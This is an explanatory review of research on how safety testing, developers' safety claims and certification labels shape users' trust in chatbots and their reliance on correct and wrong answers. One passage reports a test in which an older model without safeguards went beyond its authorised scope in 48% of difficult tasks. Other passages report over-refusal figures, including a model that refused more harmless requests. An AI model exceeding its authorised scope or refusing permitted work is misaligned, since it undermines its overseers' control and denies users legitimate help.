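# How safety testing and safety claims affect user trust in language models

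## What trust, reliance and safety testing mean

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies test new models for safety before releasing them, checking whether a model produces harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon, and whether it shows dangerous abilities or behaviour. They publish results and train the model to refuse some requests. Users see only small parts of this work, such as a line in a launch announcement, a warning under the text box or a refusal. Researchers want to know how these affect people's trust in a model, and whether people then rely on it about as much as the quality of its answers justifies.

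Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. She knows that its maker calls the model safety-tested. The chatbot says she can, and she takes one. The company's testers had checked how the model responds to a set of test prompts, many of them probably requests for dangerous material. She may have taken that testing as evidence that the answer was correct, an inference that could be wrong even if the tests were sound. Or she may have inferred nothing from the testing and taken the pill because her back hurt and the pharmacy was closed.

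### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person does, which for a chatbot means accepting its output or acting on it. Lee and See connect the two with a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it, so trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator who trusts the automation may have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort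 than it saves.

People sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who followed a faulty navigation system off course for a full day before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

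Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour, for instance by counting how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue that a study that records only behaviour has not measured trust. They also found a problem with the most popular questionnaire, a 12-item scale from 2000 that researchers often reduce to a single score running from distrust to trust. When 1,485 people used it to rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, the single score fitted the data badly, and trust and distrust came out as separate factors. A safety claim might therefore reduce distrust without increasing trust much, and a single score would not distinguish the two effects.

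Trust and reliance do not always change together. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, cites earlier work in which features of the task changed how much people relied on an AI without a matching change in their reported trust. It also cites interventions that made people deliberate, which reduced their acceptance of bad advice, though they rated the experience less favourably.

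### What a safety claim gives a user reason to believe

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides the grounds for trusting someone into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence means wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person deciding whether to trust finds acceptable. Each can vary without the others. In the paper's example, a well-meaning mentor who doesn't know how the company works damages the career of the employee they are trying to help.

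Their model describes two people in an organisation, and a chatbot fits it awkwardly, partly because it isn't obvious whom the woman with the ibuprofen is trusting. Benevolence and integrity, if they apply here at all, seem to describe the company, while ability describes how well the chatbot gets drug interactions right. Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines by replacing the three grounds with performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They add that people infer one from another. Someone who knows what the designers intended can guess how the system works, and from that estimate how well it performs.

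This seems to be how the woman got from "safety-tested" to "this answer is right". She has learnt something about the company's intentions, and perhaps its procedures, and uses that to estimate how well the chatbot performs, which she has never observed. New users may be especially prone to this. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have reports from third parties but little experience of their own. Lee and See also cite research on close relationships in which trust based on someone's motives proved less fragile than trust based only on their track record. This may not carry over to chatbots, but if it does, a user won over by a safety claim could be slow to change her mind when the answers turn out wrong.

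Her inference has some basis, but the evidence for it is weak. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "safety" means different things in different fields, and that in healthcare it may include diagnostic accuracy. A company that is careful about weapons may well be careful about facts too. But a developer can change which requests a model declines without changing how accurate its answers are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Adding or removing those safeguards changes which requests get an answer, but it doesn't make the model's answers about pharmacology more accurate.

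Marketing can blur the difference between behaving safely and giving correct answers. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model (meaning, roughly, that it does what people intend) and tells users they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The post then describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This result is a decent reason to expect Astra to stay within bounds when it runs a task, but not to expect it to answer a question about ibuprofen correctly.

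Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how much a user's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A user with high functional specificity could be confident that a model will refuse to help with a bomb and still check what it tells her about medicines. If she instead has one level of trust for the whole system, her calibration, meaning the agreement between how often she expects the system to be right and how often it is, will be poor wherever the system's abilities are uneven. Later sections report how large the measured gaps are.

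### Counting good and bad reliance

More reliance is not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong answers and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct answers from wrong ones and act on the difference. A user's discrimination is the rate at which they accept correct answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

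Suppose a chatbot gives the woman 100 answers over a year, of which 80 are correct. She accepts 76 of the correct answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Then the company adds a reassuring safety label, and over the next 100 answers, again with 80 correct, she accepts all 80 and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 80 |
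| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 95% |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 5 points |

The label has made her rely on the chatbot more and made her worse at spotting its mistakes. Yet she does slightly better on a crude measure, the total number of right decisions. She made 80 without the label (76 correct answers accepted and 4 wrong ones rejected) and 81 with it. Most of the answers are correct, so accepting nearly all of them works fairly well. On a harder subject, where only 60 answers in 100 are correct, the same acceptance rates would give her 65 right decisions without the label and 62 with it.

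That count also treats all mistakes as equal. With the label, she got four more correct answers but also three more wrong ones, which leaves her worse off if a wrong answer is more than a third worse for her than a missed correct one. With drug interactions, it easily could be. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure over-reliance or under-reliance and ask only whether a person with AI does better than the person alone. By that measure, the label in the first version of this example would have been a small success.

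Acceptance is a rough measure of reliance. If the woman already thought ibuprofen was fine, a researcher can learn little from her agreement with the chatbot. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review take people through the decision in steps, so researchers can compare what someone thought before the advice with what they decided afterwards. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes that even then, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether someone weighed the advice or accepted it without scrutiny.

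Records of real conversations are even harder to interpret. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, users asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. In the other cases they carried on, which might mean they agreed, didn't care, or had checked it elsewhere.

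### How a safety evaluation works

Developers run many kinds of safety evaluation, some of them long simulations with software agents. The basic kind, and the one behind most refusal figures, goes like this:

1. The developer decides what the model must not help with and collects prompts. Some are harmful requests. Others are harmless but may sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Testers need both, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful set.
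2. Testers put each prompt to the model and record the response. They may test the model bare, without the filters that surround it in the public product.
3. A judge, which can be a person or another language model, compares each response with the developer's policy.
4. Testers turn the judgments into rates. The refusal rate is the share of a set of prompts that the model refuses, and over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds that the model gave a harmful answer.
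5. The developer publishes the rates in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* shows how a developer reports safety test results. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor. It refused 0.08% of benign requests, compared with 0.05% for its predecessor, a difference well within the margins of error.

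A user can't work out her own chance of getting a bad answer from such figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its test conversations are deliberately difficult, with many cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its main measure, the safe completion rate, is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. This differs from a refusal rate because a model can pass by answering part of a question safely. For separate tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and limits, OpenAI adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These problems add to the difficulty judges have in scoring refusals.

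Accuracy results appear elsewhere in these documents. OpenAI separately reports results on HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions, which is more relevant for the woman with the ibuprofen. Safety and accuracy don't necessarily improve together. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that the model was much less prone to making things up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's mental-health scores for that model cover only policy violations, when he cares most about whether the response helps or harms the user. His complaint is fair, since an answer can comply with every rule and still be bad advice.

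### Refusing because of harm and refusing for lack of knowledge

A refusal is a response that declines a request, citing either harm or policy (a safety refusal) or a lack of information (a knowledge refusal). In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched prompts that show how similar the two can look. A model asked how to find the phone number of a person who doesn't exist should reply that it has no such information, but if the person is real and the number is private, it should decline on privacy grounds.

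Son and colleagues wrote 213 such sets, pairing each prompt the model should refuse with a near-identical one it should answer. They then compared the internal activations of three small open models and a retrained version of each. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from those activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above guessing. They conclude that the models share a mechanism for refusing, and that the grounds for the refusal emerge mostly in later layers. However, they kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the less clear-cut cases are missing.

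Real chatbots often give responses that are hard to classify. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, describes a spectrum that includes cautious answers with a disclaimer and guesses that follow a claim of not knowing. If the chatbot had told the woman "I can't help with that, please ask a pharmacist", she couldn't have known whether it lacked the information or was following a rule. The difference affects how much she should trust its other answers. A model that declines when it is likely to be wrong will be right more often when it does answer, whereas one that declines because a policy forbids the subject may have the information and be no more accurate about anything else.

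Her case has several steps. Testers evaluate the model. The company makes a claim based on the results, or the model refuses one of her requests. Her trust in the model rises or falls, and she accepts or rejects its next answer. Whether she is better off depends on whether that answer was right. Evidence about one step doesn't necessarily apply to the next. A survey of trust doesn't measure whether people accept answers, and an experiment that counts accepted answers usually doesn't measure what happens when people act on them, such as by taking the pill. A refusal rate is measured at the first step, before any users are involved.

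## How closely users' trust follows a model's accuracy

The experiments described here tested how well people judge a chatbot without a safety label, which gives a baseline for studying a label's effect on trust. People could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Some things, such as longer explanations, made them more confident without helping them tell the two apart. It is harder to say how much people overestimate a model overall, because that depends on how often the model is wrong, and the researchers largely determined the error rate by choosing the questions.

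### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose the woman with the ibuprofen estimates, for each of 100 answers, how likely the chatbot is to be right. (The numbers are again invented.) She puts 60 of the answers at 90%, and 45 of those, or 75%, are right. She puts the other 40 at 60%, and 20 of those, or 50%, are right. So she is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages these gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

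ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, confₘ is her average confidence in that group, and accₘ is the share of those answers that were correct. Her ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, and a perfectly calibrated user would score 0. The formula ignores whether confidence was above or below accuracy, so someone who trusted the chatbot too little could also score 0.13.

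A user can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which answers to reject. If a chatbot is right 65 times in 100 and a user gives every answer a 65% chance of being correct, her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but her estimates don't help her decide whether to take a particular pill. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models' own confidence, which can match their average accuracy without separating correct answers from errors.

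The usual measure of the second ability is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a confidence level as a cut-off and works out what share of the correct answers, and what share of the wrong ones, lie above it. Repeating this for every cut-off and plotting one share against the other gives the curve. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

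AUC = (pairs where the correct answer got the higher rating) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

Say she rates three correct answers at 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones at 70% and 50%. That makes six pairs, and she has five of them in the right order. The exception is the correct answer at 60%, which she rated below the wrong one at 70%. Her AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. (Ties normally count as half.)

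If a user only accepts or rejects answers, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. A 15-point difference, for example, gives an AUC of 0.575. This lets researchers compare experiments that recorded decisions with experiments that asked for percentages.

### How people rate a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues applied both measures to people and to the models they were judging. GPT-3.5 (2022) and Google's PaLM 2 (2023) answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered short-answer trivia questions. In the main experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

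The researchers measured the models' confidence using internal probabilities, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, compared with the other letters. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
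|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People's AUC was about 0.6 for all three models, not far above guessing. Their calibration was much worse than the model's for the two older systems, mostly because people were overconfident, but only slightly worse for GPT-4o mini. The type of question also changed, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to the newer model.

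Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it. Their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the other participants, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the multiple-choice experiments, where participants also chose an answer themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

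A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54, against 0.57 for the bare statements).

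Steyvers and colleagues offer two compatible guesses about why models write such convincing explanations. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, the text most likely to follow may be a defence of it. The model contains information about which answers are doubtful, but readers mostly don't see it. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that doubtful answers came with "I am not sure", people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 (a later section covers hedged wording).

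Even a user who could see the model's confidence directly would make many mistakes, because an AUC of 0.75 means that when a correct answer is compared with an incorrect one, the model is more confident in the incorrect one about a quarter of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites a similar average AUC of 0.79 for one method of estimating models' uncertainty, across 30 combinations of model and task. It also gives an example in which a model is wrong 25% of the time and its developer wants to cut that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers. Although the model's confidence is well calibrated, the developer has to discard more than half of the correct answers. A cautious user who accepts only the answers that seem safest faces the same trade-off, with less reliable information about which answers are correct.

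### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first observed 16 people using ChatGPT with GPT-4o to complete tasks in June 2024. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants submitted the wrong answer in 9 of those 13. Their confidence in these wrong answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than in the correct answers they accepted. Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that follow-up prompts can make people more confident in an answer without correcting their mistakes.

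The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers prepared using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was wrong half the time, and participants got no feedback. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

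| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. Adding an explanation made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Adding sources made them accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

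Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, so any benefit they got from sources came without opening one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they were still wrong most of the time. The test conditions were also favorable to sources, since all the links were real and relevant. Biswas and Lin cite other research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, so the benefit probably depends on good links and on people reading them.

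Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes", then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. They seem to read explanations to some extent, but a plain contradiction usually didn't stop them from accepting the answer. The contradictions occurred naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject correct answers.

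### Answers that users cannot check

Unlike Kim's participants, who could use common sense or click a link, the woman with the ibuprofen may have no independent way to judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to create that situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

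R1 is a reasoning model, which means it generates a long text working through the problem before it answers. Some participants saw this text, called a reasoning trace, and others saw a summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A third group saw an explanation defending the answer, which another model wrote afterwards. A fourth group saw arguments for and against the answer, and the last group saw only the answer.

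| What users saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't really support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted many more correct ones. The trace helped people tell right from wrong as well as the two-sided explanations did. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem,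 those who saw the trace made the most accurate judgments (58.9% correct, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer).

The one-sided explanation is more plausibly misleading, since people who saw it accepted wrong answers most often. But with 25 people in each group, each figure in that column is based on about 100 judgments and has a standard error of around 5 points, so even the 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations could be chance. The study is much better evidence that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in all five groups, even though they lost money by doing so. The discrimination scores correspond to AUCs between 0.53 and 0.61, so the best group did about as well as the people who had judged GPT-3.5's exam answers, although the two experiments were very different and used models about three years apart.

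### How much depends on the model's error rate

In all three experiments, the researchers chose questions so that the model got between 37% and 50% of them wrong. Some of the results would be very different with a more accurate model.

The clearest case is the main measure in Palod and colleagues, false trust, which is the share of the answers users judged correct that were actually wrong. It was 41.9% for the reasoning trace. If people still accepted 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, but the model was wrong only 10% of the time, they would accept about 68 correct answers and 5 wrong ones out of every 100. False trust would fall to about 7%, even though users would be no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

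People's overconfidence in a model similarly depends on its error rate. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions evenly across the model's levels of confidence. If people had been equally confident about the broad sample, they would have overestimated the model much less and might even have underestimated it. The paper therefore doesn't show that people overestimate today's chatbots by a particular amount.

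The error rate also affects whether explanations do more good than harm. In Kim's experiment, adding an explanation to an answer without sources raised acceptance by 11 points for correct answers and by 4.6 points for wrong ones. With Theta wrong half the time, participants gave the right answer in 47.7% of cases with an explanation and 44.5% without. If the chatbot were wrong 10% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, they would give the right answer in 72.1% of cases with an explanation and 62.7% without. So explanations, like the invented safety label earlier, can increase over-reliance and still raise the number of right decisions. Whether that leaves people better off again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A later section covers patients who use chatbots to decide what to do about their symptoms.

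The low AUCs and the effect of length seem to have more to do with how people read fluent text than with the model's accuracy. An AUC compares correct answers with wrong ones, so changing the proportion of each doesn't change it directly. A better model would not obviously make people less impressed by long explanations, but it might make them less careful. Someone who has seen 200 correct answers in a row may stop looking for mistakes, and experiments with 8 or 40 questions are too short to test this. A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

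### Why ratings cannot stand in for reliance

A single trust rating can't show both how often someone accepts a chatbot's correct answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Measuring both rates means recording what people do with the answers, which is much more expensive than asking how far they trust the chatbot. If two people use a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, one might accept 95% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, while the other accepts 80% of both. Each would accept 80 answers in 100, and they might well give the same trust rating, but the first would accept 4 wrong answers and the second would accept 16.

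Ratings and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, and their rating of how much it helped them decide from 2.91 to 4.59. Yet they accepted the answer less often, 68.2% of the time instead of 78.2%. People probably think better of a response they can check, even when checking it leads them to reject the answer. A researcher who saw only the ratings would probably have concluded that sources make people more gullible. Neither rating asked about trust directly, but a question about trust could easily pick up the same approval.

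Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model wrote without seeing R1's reasoning, and for 56.5% of R1's actual traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer much less often but judged it correctly 66.7% of the time.

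### What people do in real conversations

People using a chatbot at home may pay less attention to whether its answers are right than participants in an experiment, who know that some answers may be wrong and that their opinion is wanted. The logs that Biswas and Lin studied, from 2023 to 2025, give some idea of how often users question what they read: the overall rate was 28.7%. After users accepted an answer in one reply, their next message asked for support ("Are you sure?") 8.2% of the time and disagreed 10.1% of the time.

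Questioning varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. That group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing, perhaps because users complain when code doesn't run. Users also had little to check. About a third of the responses appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and the second may be too low, because saved conversations don't always keep the links that users saw. Even so, most everyday answers seem to have lacked the sources that helped people in Kim's experiment.

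In one of the two collections, the rate at which users questioned models ranged from 20.1% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 34.8% for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o, the stronger model. These figures give no sign that users question less accurate models more. They don't prove that scrutiny is unrelated to accuracy, because people may have given GPT-4o harder tasks or become warier by then.

Researchers can't tell from logs how closely trust follows accuracy. Logs don't record whether the answers were right, which researchers would need to know to calculate over-reliance, calibration or an AUC. They also don't record whether a user who carried on believed the answer. Even the label "accepting" is uncertain, because in Biswas and Lin's data a language model assigned it and a human reviewer agreed 81% of the time.

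The logs also leave out any answer the user didn't reply to, because the researchers needed a next message to classify. If the woman reads that ibuprofen is fine, closes the window and takes the pill, she has relied completely on an answer that isn't in the data.

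## How certificates and developers' safety claims change trust

People who can barely tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones might reasonably leave the checking to someone better qualified. A certificate or a developer's safety claim lets them do that. This helps if the expert checked what the user cares about and the user interprets the result correctly. Most experiments on certificates involve other kinds of AI, such as systems for hiring or for identifying bacteria, and many participants only read about the system, so the results may not hold for chatbots.

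### From a standard to a label

A certificate usually starts with a standard, which is a list of requirements. An auditor checks a product against the list, and a product that passes can carry a label. A user who sees the label infers something about the product, and she may correct that inference after using the product.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied how people react to a real label, the Digital Trust Label of the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative. A company can volunteer a product, such as a chatbot, for an audit. Outside auditors check it against 35 criteria, and a separate committee of auditing experts reviews their report. The company has to fix any faults before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

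Of the 35 criteria, 12 concern security, 8 data protection, 9 reliability and 6 the fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues' example of a reliability criterion is that the provider must protect the service from interruption. The woman with the ibuprofen would probably take "reliability" to mean that the chatbot's answers are usually right, but a chatbot could meet this criterion and still get drug interactions wrong.

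Some users seem to notice this limitation. In interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues found that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about how well the AI performs were harder to address. The interviewees strongly preferred independent audits. The interviews also showed that it is hard to convey a criterion like "fairness", which can mean different things. However, researchers had asked the interviewees to think about labels, and a user who only glances at a logo before typing may not think about what it covers.

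Even a certificate based entirely on accuracy would apply to the whole system, so it could help users choose a chatbot but wouldn't help them tell which of its answers are wrong. It could also make them worse at spotting wrong answers if it persuaded them to stop checking.

### Labels and trust in systems people haven't used

After the interviews, Scharowski and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 people about six uses of AI. Three had high stakes (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three had low stakes (music preferences, route planning and price comparison). The label significantly increased trust and willingness to use the AI in both groups, and the increase was larger when the stakes were high. The researchers compared each person's ratings with and without the label, which makes the comparison more precise but also makes it fairly easy for respondents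 to guess what the researchers hope to see.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that problem in the first of their three experiments by showing the label to some people and not to others. They measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is a judgment that the system is competent and dependable, while affective trust is closer to an emotional bond. A simple label increased both, and it also increased people's intention to use the AI. Cognitive trust accounted for most of the link between the label and that intention.

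That result is a little worrying because only part of what the label certified concerns whether a system gives correct answers. The label stood for "Trustworthy AI", a set of requirements from a European Commission expert group that covers human control, preventing harm, fairness and explicability as well as technical robustness. Like the woman who heard that her chatbot was safety-tested, participants seem to have taken a sign of good conduct largely as evidence of competence.

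The first experiment had a fairly narrow sample of 128 people, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages. The participants' average age was 27.7, and 68% lived in Germany. The researchers had removed 38 other people, nearly a quarter of the original group, for failing an attention check. They chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

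In another of the experiments, a label that listed the Trustworthy AI principles increased perceived trustworthiness and intention to use the AI more than a simple label did. This is compatible with *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study in which people worried that technical metrics on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. A short list of principles is much easier to read than a table of error rates, and more reassuring. Participants couldn't check whether the system followed the principles, so the extra trust may have been like the extra confidence that people got from long explanations.

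*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not affect participants' trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification of the AI system, but they understood verification seals least well.

Who issues the certificate most plausibly explains the mixed results. Scharowski and colleagues describe a certifier as a "trust surrogate", meaning that users judge whether they trust the institution behind the label instead of whether they trust the AI. If they have never heard of the institution, or dislike it, the label gives them little reason to trust the AI. Consistent with this, German participants who compared certificates with different features cared most about which organisation had issued them, and self-certification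 made almost no difference to their ratings. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* also discussed trust in labels and their issuers separately from trust in AI, and many liked the idea of a central body issuing labels.

The evidence on issuers from *In seal we trust?* is limited because researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution. People who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in general or understand seals better. A stronger experiment would put the same seal on the same system and vary only the issuer's name.

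Another possible explanation is that a label only helps when people have doubts. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of certificates for automated investment advisers, describes earlier work on a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness below which a label can increase trust and above which it adds nothing. If this holds for chatbots, a label would increase trust most in the least trustworthy systems. That would be fine if weak systems couldn't get certified, but dangerous if the certifier were lenient.

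A label with several levels might avoid some of this. The labels in Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2026) rate data security and data privacy on three levels, so a product can get a poor rating as well as a good one. With an ordinary certificate, a product that fails has no label, and a user may not notice its absence. This could matter a lot, since users often presume that safeguards are in place, as Pfeuffer (2026) observes in a separate paper on trust in AI. Someone who already assumes that a chatbot protects her data won't be surprised by a good rating, but a poor one might change what she types.

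### What happens when a certified system makes mistakes

In the results so far, participants never found out whether the certified system worked well. Wischnewski and three colleagues let people use one in a larger experiment, which they presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. The figures here come from *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the consulting company OwnYourAI, so they deserve less weight than figures from the paper itself.

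According to the summary, 644 people in an online study used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems, and reliable with unreliable ones. They measured trust and vigilance (roughly, how watchful people were) before and after people used the system.

Before use, average trust was 3.53 for a certified system and 3.19 for an uncertified one, and average vigilance was 3.67 and 3.87 respectively. OwnYourAI describes these differences as a 10.7% increase in trust and a 5.2% reduction in vigilance, but a percentage of a questionnaire score means very little. The certificate increased trust by about a third of a point and reduced vigilance by a fifth of a point. The summary gives no standard deviations, so it isn't clear how these differences compare with the ordinary variation between people.

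The fall in vigilance matters more for chatbot users than its size might suggest, because most people are already poor at spotting wrong answers. A certificate might still be worthwhile if certified systems made far fewer mistakes. But if the auditors looked mainly at privacy and security, users would become less careful about errors because of an audit that mostly didn't check for them.

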